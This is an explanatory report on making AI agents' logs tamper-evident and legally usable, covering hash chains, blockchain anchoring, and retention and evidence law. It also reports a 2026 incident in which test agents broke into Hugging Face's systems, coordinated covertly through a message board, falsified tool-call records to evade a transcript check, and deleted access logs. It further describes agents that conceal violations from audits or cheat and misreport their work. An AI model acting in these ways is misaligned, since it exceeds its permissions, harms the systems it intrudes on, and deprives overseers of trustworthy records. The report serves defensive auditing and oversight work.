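A timestamping authority will sign whatever it receives, so the retailer could get two conflicting roots signed on the same day and later produce whichever one suited it. The seller is safe only if she receives each root when it is signed, or if a public log or ledger holds them all. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines two of these methods by giving the sealed record of each agent run a trusted timestamp and adding a Merkle log for each customer.

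Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. They say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor. They favour a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A retailer and its sellers probably don't need a blockchain, because their contract could name a timestamping authority and require the retailer to send out each signed root.

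A blockchain still requires some agreement, because the verifier has to know which account on the ledger belongs to the retailer. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish this in a signed statement. Two conflicting roots for the same period under one account would be evidence of misconduct. But a retailer could secretly use two accounts to anchor two histories, and the seller would not discover this without learning of the other account.

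### The Agent Flight Recorder, built and tested

The Agent Flight Recorder, the format with eight fields per action, comes with a working prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that combines most of these methods:

1. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes the event in a fixed binary encoding, so that the same data always produce the same hash. With a looser encoding, one program might write "80" and another "80.0", and the hashes would differ.
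2. It stores the content of the event separately and puts the content's hash into a short record. Each record also contains the hash of the one before.
3. After a batch of events, 100 in the main tests, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links the batch to earlier ones by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value will not match.
4. Another program publishes Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. The content of the events stays off the ledger.

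The researchers tested the recorder mainly on synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. It used a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event. The abstract presents these figures as added overhead, but the results list them as totals, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. When the recorder closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction, the delay rises to about 30 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the model's response time, and a month's records would occupy about 20 megabytes.

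They also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The runs contained 38 events in total. A plain log took 2.4 microseconds, and the recorder added about 14. This test measured only overhead, and the runs contained no approvals or handovers between agents.

The researchers estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. They measured how much computation each transaction needed on a test network, then assumed a fee for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. The same anchors would cost $6,885 at the fee they assumed for Ethereum itself.

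Their model also assumes one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in 100 seconds. The refund agent makes about one tool call a minute, so an entry could go unanchored for 100 minutes. The retailer would do better to anchor at fixed intervals. Anchoring every ten minutes would cost about $9 over 28 days on the low-cost network and almost $28,000 on Ethereum.

To test tamper detection, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and created forked logs that shared a beginning and then diverged.

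| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final event, which has no successor. The Merkle tree caught them because the recorder had fixed the batch's hashes when it closed the batch. No configuration raised a false alarm. These rates mostly confirm that the program implements the mathematics correctly, since any edit to a hashed entry changes its hash. They don't measure how often an intruder would succeed against a real company. For example, the researchers say that if an intruder takes over the machine and removes the end of the log, detecting the removal requires a copy kept elsewhere.

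They did not test a timestamping authority or transparency log for comparison, so the results cannot show whether the blockchain is worth its cost.

The recorder also made investigations easier in simulated incidents. When the researchers searched a plain log for the policy check on a destructive command, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the correct one. The improvement comes from the separate fields and the search method, and would be the same without hashes.

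### What a verified entry proves

Suppose the retailer anchors a root at noon, and the seller later receives an entry with an inclusion proof leading to that root. She can conclude that this exact entry existed by noon and hasn't changed since, provided that the hash function is sound and she has the right root. She also needs the entry itself. If the retailer loses the log's content, the anchor is still evidence that a log existed, but nobody can restore the content from the anchor.

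The noon anchor proves only that the entry was written by noon. If nobody approved the $310 refund at 10:42, someone could write an approval at 11:50 and date it 10:42, and the anchor would preserve the false time. More frequent anchors shorten the time in which someone can backdate an entry.

The proof establishes that the entry has not changed since the anchor (integrity), but not that the log contains every event (completeness). If the refund tool never reported the $310 refund to the recorder, the $35 refund would become entry 2, and every hash would still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design. Stone's draft lists completeness among the things it proves, but defines it as no one having inserted actions into the chain or deleted them from it, which does not cover an action that never entered the chain.

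Financial auditors have long checked separately whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to agents' logs. To support a claim that a log is complete and unaltered, an operator should have its chain and signatures checked against keys and a root that another party holds, and should test its completeness against a record that the agent does not write. For refunds, that record could be the payments company's list. Comparing the two would show which payments are missing from the log and which entries match no payment and may have been invented.

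*Hearsay* (2026) uses a similar two-way comparison to check the record that a harness writes. A separate process logs every request to the model and every reply in a ledger that the harness cannot change. The ledger is also chained and publicly timestamped.

The proof also does not establish that the log's entries are true. If the harness wrote "approved by employee 0417" when nobody had approved anything, the chain would protect that false entry as well as it would a true one. Stone concedes that a malicious agent could fabricate actions and still produce a valid chain. Likewise, *Hearsay* explains that a ledger entry containing the agent's own words shows that the agent produced them, but not whether they are true.

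No method of this kind protects entries written after an intruder takes over the logging machine, because the intruder can then make it write anything. If the retailer anchors its log at noon and an intruder takes over at 12:40, the noon anchor exposes any change to the morning's entries. Entries written between noon and 12:40 are safe only if the retailer also uses evolving keys and keeps the starting key elsewhere. Entries from 12:40 onwards can't be trusted without outside evidence. The agent itself could be the intruder if it can run commands on the machine that keeps its log.

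### Whether hardware attestation helps

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. They can also support remote attestation, in which the processor signs a hash of the program it has loaded so that an outsider can compare it with the hash of a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway for tool calls this way, but have not built or measured it.

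Attestation would help with completeness, because the seller could check that the retailer was running an unmodified gateway instead of taking its word that nobody had switched off the recorder. The retailer would also have to keep its only payments key inside the protected area, so that payments could not bypass the gateway. Even then, someone could compromise the key that signs the attestation, a risk Bindschaedler and colleagues mention.

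It would also limit the damage from a break-in. If the isolation held, an intruder who controlled the rest of the machine could not alter the gateway or take its keys, so the gateway's record of the calls it received would remain credible. Crosby and Wallach caution that systems of this kind depend on the hardware resisting an attacker with complete physical access. The retailer, or the company that hosts its servers, has that access.

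Attestation would do little to ensure that the entries are true. If a colleague clicks the approval button on employee 0417's unlocked computer, the approval program will send "employee 0417 approved", and an unmodified gateway will record it.

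## How an intact log can still be false or incomplete

A hash chain can establish that nobody has changed the refund agent's log since the retailer anchored it. A reader who trusts that log can still go wrong in four ways:

- The event never reached the log. For example, a refund went out by a route that the recorder does not cover.
- The entry was false when the software wrote it, like an approval that nobody gave.
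- Someone removed or hid the record before an auditor could see it.
- The record existed, complete and true, and nobody read it.

Hashing helps only when someone removes an entry after the retailer has anchored it. Much of the public evidence on how these failures happen with AI agents comes from one incident in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

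OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important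 to their conclusions except where noted in the report.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. By the end they had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They could not run the research model behind roughly 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Events missing from the transcripts

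The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much this selection left out, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could identify the agent for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Someone relying on those transcripts would have missed most of the attack, even if every line in them was true.

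OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, they located the exact action behind 93. For six more, they identified the likely author. They estimate that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

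Part of the difference comes from transcripts that break off early. The rest comes mainly from resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state, erasing the recent part of its transcript and its memory of that time. In its reasoning text, one agent mentioned messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

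The board was an incomplete record of what the agents told each other. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store, but agents also exchanged files on outside services. The researchers' searches suggest that only a small minority of the relevant messages went elsewhere.

### Entries that were false when written

In at least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7%, an agent had deliberately falsified records of tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the command never ran. The result came back at once and contained "SPOOFTEST" instead of "REAL".

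The true share is probably higher, because the language model that searched the transcripts for falsified calls missed some cases that the researchers later noticed, including one by the agent that started the message board. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but they acknowledge that a skilful falsification would be designed to be harder to detect. They also argue that if agents had learned to erase all evidence of tampering, some transcripts should contain half-successful attempts, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable for the period they examined, but it doesn't cover what agents did after July 13.

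The researchers did not discover that the falsification had worked until their third visit, when they had the larger set of transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed it. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would probably have described agents that wanted to falsify records but offered no evidence that any had done so.

The agents tampered with the information in these transcripts before it reached the recorder, which then stored a false account. The researchers saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier transcript entry. The agents could reach some log files inside their containers, and they often altered or deleted them, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a separate route. Keeping the log out of an agent's reach therefore isn't enough if the agent can take control of the machine that carries out its commands.

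According to their reasoning text, the agents were trying to get past an automated check of their transcripts. They had inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that this check existed, but OpenAI had not used it. They rarely expressed interest in fooling people, but an investigator who reads the transcript still sees the same false entry.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times within the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. Agents sometimes saw the real time in the result of a tool call. The researchers used these times as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, the researchers would date step 105 to 14:02:30.

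To check the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are worst where known times are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points among them were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

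These times are good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but less useful for establishing which agent did something first. The researchers say inaccurate times could explain why at least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method the others adopted. A retailer can avoid this problem by having its recorder timestamp every action.

### Which findings are firm, and what critics objected to

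The best-supported findings are those the researchers could check against a second source. They matched messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, which supports their account of who took part and how complete the data are. They also observed directly that tools had returned false results.

The researchers are less sure of other conclusions. They think it unlikely that agents altered the message board, but agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package store by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. The agents' motives are also uncertain. A language model labelled 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the test's scorer, but the researchers had no time to check those labels carefully.

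The researchers could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the attackers. These analysts made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to take the viewpoint of the agent they were analysing. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers noticed no outright lies from the analysts, but are not confident that they would have. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore depends heavily on this model's judgement.

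Critics objected that an investigation cannot be independent when the company under investigation sets the scope, controls access to the data and can redact the result. Some wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that aviation accident investigators have. Others thought the researchers should have withdrawn, because they could not study how the behaviour began. One of the researchers replied that the root causes were outside the agreed scope.

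Wijk and colleagues address some of this criticism in their report. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with providing broader data when they asked for it. The critics are right that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the company's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. But a company that wanted only a flattering report would have had little reason to supply the fuller set of transcripts, which exposed the falsified records.

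### Removed records and traces left elsewhere

A sensible repair can destroy evidence even when nobody is trying to conceal anything. On July 4, agents put so much load on the package store that it failed, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which it said erased all the messages agents had left there. The researchers saw only one transcript from before that date.

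Intent is harder to judge when agents remove the records. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, examined how OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which draws on a Financial Times report, the firm found that the agents set up temporary email inboxes and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malicious software, and used them to download data. The agents then deleted the access logs or made them inaccessible.

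The firm's co-founder, Pippa Thompson, said the agents might have been covering their tracks deliberately, but the firm could not rule out that the restrictions of a test exercise had caused the behaviour. For example, an agent might delete an account simply because it was told to clean up after itself. An auditor can tell from the deletion that the record is lost, but would need other evidence to learn why the agent deleted it.

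The same article mentions reports that OpenAI's models breached Australian public health service websites in June and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Financial Times it was reviewing such activity and notifying organisations when it identified a potential impact on their systems. An organisation that does not examine its own access logs therefore depends on OpenAI to notice the intrusion and report it.

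Outsiders have also found agent activity without using OpenAI's logs. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that six independent investigations and data reviewed by Reuters point to more than ten previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorised communication. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, counted 18 such sites between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how another researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents used. Matching phrases are weaker evidence than a login record, so these attributions are probable rather than certain. Outsiders could make them only because the agents had written on sites that other people ran.

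### Records that nobody reads

The agents in the Hugging Face incident did little to hide the message board in their own transcripts. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages, and many had written excitedly in their reasoning text about finding one another. The activity went on for days. Many of the runs ended abruptly on July 12, for reasons the researchers don't know, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so the report does not establish whether anyone was reading the transcripts that week.

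The investigation gives an idea of how much work it takes to read the transcripts. The $400,000 of model use covered one week of activity. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of the output from three of their twelve searches of the full set of transcripts.

A company may also be reluctant to investigate. Reuters reported on a related incident in which agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Four unnamed people told Reuters that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted widening the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Simon Willison, a software developer who discusses the report, considers that denial quite narrow.

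Automated monitoring can reduce how much of a log people have to read, but only if they have time to deal with what it flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches this conclusion with an economic model of a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm. When the regulator detects more violations than its staff can review, it may build up a backlog without deterring more violations. The rate of false alarms then matters as much as the amount of detection.

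The retailer could face the same problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the refund agent's runs, it produces about 36 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, an employee would need six hours to check them. If she has two hours, she can check only twelve cases. With three wrong refunds mixed in at random, she would find about one of them, although the log contains all three.

### When more auditing leads to better concealment

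In an October 2026 working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine a different danger, that an agent may respond to audits by hiding its violations better. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes their model, in which a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent either follows an authorised path or takes an unauthorised one, and it can spend effort making a violation harder to detect. More frequent inspection deters some agents but gives those that still break the rules more reason to conceal it.

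Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit always detects an open violation and that an agent loses 100 points when its violation is detected. The agent can give up 3 points to conceal the violation, and an audit then detects it only one time in five. An agent that obeys the rules gets zero points. Each agent chooses the option that leaves it with the most points.

| Gain from violating | Audits of 2% of actions | Audits of 20% of actions |
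|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Violates openly: 3 − 2 = 1 | Obeys, since even concealment gives 3 − 3 − 4 = −4 |
| 10 points | Violates openly: 10 − 2 = 8 | Violates and conceals: 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 |

More auditing stops the agent with little to gain from violations, but leads the agent with more to gain to hide its violations. An audit used to detect every violation, but it now detects only one in five of those that remain. An operator who counted only the violations found per audit might think the agents had become much better behaved.

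Gans and Holden identify three conditions under which infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model:

1. Some evidence of a violation must survive the agent's attempts to conceal it.
2. The agent must not learn which actions the provider will audit before it acts.
3. The provider must be able to set a large enough penalty in the agent's objective.

In the example, auditing only 1% of actions would deter the agent with 10 points to gain if the penalty were above 3,500 points. At 3,500, the expected penalty (1% × ⅕ × 3,500) equals the 7 points the agent keeps after using 3 on concealment. If those 3 points were enough for complete erasure, the agent would keep the other 7 however large the penalty. Keeping the selection of audits secret matters just as much, because an agent that knows no audit is coming has no penalty to fear. *Blindfold* (2026) proposes a way to hide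 the random selection from the agent.

The model assumes that an agent weighs its gains against the chance of punishment. Real agents may not, and Nordqvist stresses that the result is a theoretical prediction. The Hugging Face agents falsified records because they expected someone to check them, which fits the prediction in one respect. But there was no comparable group of agents that didn't expect checks, so the incident does not test the model.

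A retailer that rents its model cannot set penalties in the model's training, but it can keep evidence where the agent cannot erase it and randomly select runs for review after they finish. It can also let the agent stop without completing a task. Gans and Holden show that an agent facing an impossible task may prefer to break a rule if it receives credit only for completing the task. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. The refund agent might face a similar choice when an order record is missing, so the retailer should count a referral to an employee as a proper result.

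### Comparing independent records

The first precaution is to keep the log out of the agent's reach. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on whether coding agents cheat when under pressure to pass tests, recorded every action from outside the agents' containers. Some agents cheated and hid it in their reports, but they could not tamper with the log, so the researchers could check the reports against it.

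The Hugging Face transcripts show why an operator should also compare its log with one kept by the system the agent acted on. When Wijk and colleagues traced messages from the board back to the transcripts, some were missing, which revealed gaps that nobody could have found by reading the transcripts alone. They also had Hugging Face's own account, which says the company cut off access on July 13. In the transcripts from that day, agents discover that their stolen credentials no longer work.

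For the refund agent, the second record is the payments company's ledger. Each day, a program that the agent cannot change should download the ledger with its own read-only login. If the agent or its harness supplied the ledger data, a compromised agent could falsify both sides of the comparison. The program then checks every log entry against the ledger and every ledger entry against the log, matching them by run number, order and amount. Checking only the retailer's log entries would miss any payment that was never logged.

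| Retailer's log | Payments company's ledger | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $80, order 58231 | $80, order 58231 | The payment went out as recorded |
| No entry | $140, order 58262 | The payment bypassed the recorder, or someone else used the key |
| $60, order 58270, confirmed | No entry | The confirmation is false, or the payment is still pending |
| $24, order 58275 | $240, order 58275 | The log has a false amount, or a faulty tool changed the request |

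The comparison also reduces how much an employee has to read. If one run in 200 produced a mismatch, the employee would have about 100 cases to examine in 28 days, or three or four a day. Many would be payments that crossed midnight, which the program could clear by checking again the next day.

A match means only that the payment went out as recorded. The $180 refund for the undamaged mixer would appear in both records with the same amount. The ledger contains no approvals, so the retailer has to check those against the log of the program employees use to give them. The agent should not be able to operate that program.

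## How long records are kept, who may read them, and how courts treat them

The retailer can compare its log with the payments company's ledger only while both records exist. A seller may dispute a refund after eight months, and a regulator may ask questions after three years. Some laws set a minimum time for keeping records. Data-protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but a court can suspend the deletion.

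### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but systems for selecting job applicants generally are. Suppose the retailer also uses an agent that ranks applicants for its shops in France.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and while it is in use.

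Two other articles require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same duty for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. If the retailer built the hiring agent itself on a rented model, it would probably be both provider and deployer.

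Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The retailer doesn't control the logs on the model company's servers, so it could meet the six-month minimum without ever holding the exact text that the model received.

Article 12 leaves most of the design of logs open. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It lists none for a hiring agent. The article also doesn't mention hashes, signatures or copies held by outsiders, or require a reason for each decision.

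*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, as is usual, is not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The practical point is sound, since a log that omits a recruiter's review cannot show whether she did one. The paper's reading of the law is less secure, because Article 12 mentions the people involved only in the biometric case.

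None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

A system already in use on its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the retailer starts using its hiring agent in November 2027 and the model company replaces the model in 2028, the retailer will have to decide whether that is a significant design change, because the amended article does not settle this.

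### Standards for AI logs

The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay, and two of those standards concern logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment.

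CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* is more exact than Article 12 in some ways. It defines traceability as the ability to use logs to reconstruct how a system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could verify both without learning why the model ranked one applicant above another.

The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing human review could be something to log. Where harm might be irreversible, the draft requires records to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help an applicant who learns of an unfair rejection after a year, when the six-month minimum would already have passed.

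CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the standard, about six months before the first deadline. Companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

### Limits on keeping personal data

The refund agent's log contains names, orders and complaints, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to its data about the retailer's European customers. Article 5's data minimisation principle restricts personal data to what the purpose requires, and its storage limitation principle restricts how long a company may keep the data in a form that identifies people. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it.

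Despite this right, a company may keep data that it needs to meet a duty under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim. The retailer could therefore keep evidence of a disputed $240 refund, but it would struggle to justify keeping every customer's email indefinitely in case someone sues.

For high-risk systems, each law makes an exception for the other. The AI Act's minimum applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where a legal duty, such as that minimum, requires keeping the data. Datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for a company's retention schedule. That reading is workable, but the minimum doesn't specify which personal details the logs must contain. The hiring agent's log may need an applicant's reference number and ranking but not the full CV.

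### Erasing data from a chained log

A hash chain appears to make erasure impossible, because removing an entry breaks every later link. Engineers avoid the problem by keeping personal data out of the chain:

1. When a run begins, the software creates a random key and uses it to encrypt the customer's email and the other personal content.
2. It puts the encrypted content in ordinary storage, where the retailer can delete it, and puts only a hash of the encrypted content in the chain.
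3. When the customer makes a valid request, the retailer destroys the key, including any backup copies, and deletes the encrypted content.
4. It adds a new entry recording the erasure, the date and who authorised it, so that a later auditor doesn't mistake the gap for a cover-up.

The chain still verifies after the erasure, because it never contained the email. An auditor can confirm that an entry existed at that point but can no longer read its content. If the amount and the approval were encrypted under the same key as the email, nobody could check whether the refund followed the rule. The retailer should therefore encrypt the email separately from the payment details, which it may have to keep for its accounts.

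If the software hashed the readable text "$240, order 58213" instead of the encrypted version, someone who guessed the format could recover the text from the hash long after the retailer had deleted everything else. With five-digit order numbers and amounts below $1,000, there are about 10 billion combinations (100,000 orders × 100,000 amounts in cents), which a modern graphics card can try in about a second. Sharif's proposed format, which replaces a tool's parameters with their hash, has this weakness unless the software adds a secret random value before hashing.

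It is uncertain whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, warned in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains that hashed or encrypted data can still be personal data and that technical impossibility doesn't excuse non-compliance. The EU's Court of Justice took a more flexible view in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, holding that data with the names removed may be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether that holder can realistically identify the person.

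On that reasoning, a hash of encrypted content is probably harmless once the key and the content are gone. The readable fields beside it are a bigger concern. If the chain still holds a run number and the payments company's ledger lists the same number next to a card, the retailer could work out who the customer was. The retailer should instead put a random reference in the chain and link references to customers in a separate table that it can delete.

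### How long different records last

Companies outside the retailer's control hold part of the evidence and delete it on their own schedules. Under their published 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic by default kept the inputs and outputs of business API customers for up to about 30 days. Both made exceptions for legal duties, and Anthropic kept content flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Some features stored data longer at the customer's request. Providers revise these terms, so the retailer has to check its own contract.

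Providers offer zero-retention agreements to approved customers. If the retailer has one, only the retailer could hold the exact text, and if it kept only hashes, nobody would have the text.

Security logs can disappear even sooner, because many have a maximum size instead of a fixed retention period. Once the log is full, the software overwrites the oldest entries. The security log in Microsoft Windows has commonly had a default limit of 20 megabytes. At 500 bytes per entry, it holds about 40,000 entries, and a machine that records ten events a second would fill it in just over an hour. By the time someone notices an agent's break-in, the record of how it entered may be gone. An operator can prevent this by sending entries to a separate store as the software writes them.

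Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep many records for three or six years. For decades, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage. Since 2023, it has been able to use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion and who made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original record.

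The SEC's alternative requires the firm to keep the earlier version of a changed entry, so a hash chain alone wouldn't qualify. If someone changed "$310" to "$31", nobody could use the chain to recover the original figure.

| Record | Usual period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system in the EU | At least six months, once the duties apply | The system's purpose; other laws |
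| The model company's copy of inputs and outputs | About 30 days by default in 2025 terms | Zero-retention terms; flagged content; a court order |
| A security log with a size limit | Until the space runs out | Traffic; the operator's settings |
| A US broker-dealer's records | Often three or six years | The type of record |

If a seller disputes a refund on day 45, the model company's copy and the entries in a small security log will probably be gone under the default terms. Before the shortest of these retention periods ends, the retailer should copy any records it expects to need.

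### When a court order overrides deletion

In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, even if its usual schedule would delete them. If it loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps, and they can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable.

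A court can order a company to keep logs for longer than its own policy allows. In a copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers argued that the company was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves and those that OpenAI would normally have removed after 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to its users, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

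According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements because it had no stored logs to preserve for them. A preservation order stops a company from deleting records but doesn't make it record something it never stored. For other users, a court order could override the promise to delete within 30 days.

The parties later agreed to end the continuing duty to preserve new data. OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. As a result, OpenAI preserved conversations from people who had no part in the lawsuit, and some of these became available to the publishers' lawyers and experts.

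An order like this can conflict with a European customer's erasure request. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so it doesn't cover a New York court order. The exception for legal claims may help, but a company would have to explain why the claim required that customer's data.

### How a log becomes evidence

Before an American court considers what a log proves, the party offering the log must show that it is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying.

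Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. Suppose the retailer sues a seller over the $310 refund. A technician hashes the original log file and the copy made for the court, then certifies that the hashes match. The judge can then accept the copy as authentic unless the seller raises a genuine challenge.

Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. The person certifying them has to show that the process produces an accurate result. For an agent, the certificate should specify which process it covers. An engineer could honestly certify that the gateway records every request it receives, with the correct amount and time, but she couldn't give the same assurance that the model chooses the correct refund.

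A party can accept that a log is authentic and still argue that it is wrong or inadmissible. One likely objection is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true. The federal rule concerns statements by people, so courts have generally admitted purely automatic entries, such as the time of a payment. An employee's note explaining why he approved a refund is a person's statement and needs an exception, often the one for regular business records. A model-generated message that reads "the customer sent a photo of the damage" doesn't clearly belong to either category, but a court can avoid the question if the photo itself is available.

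Under EU law, if a record has a qualified electronic timestamp from an approved service, courts presume that the date is accurate and that the data haven't changed since. They don't presume that the entry itself is true.

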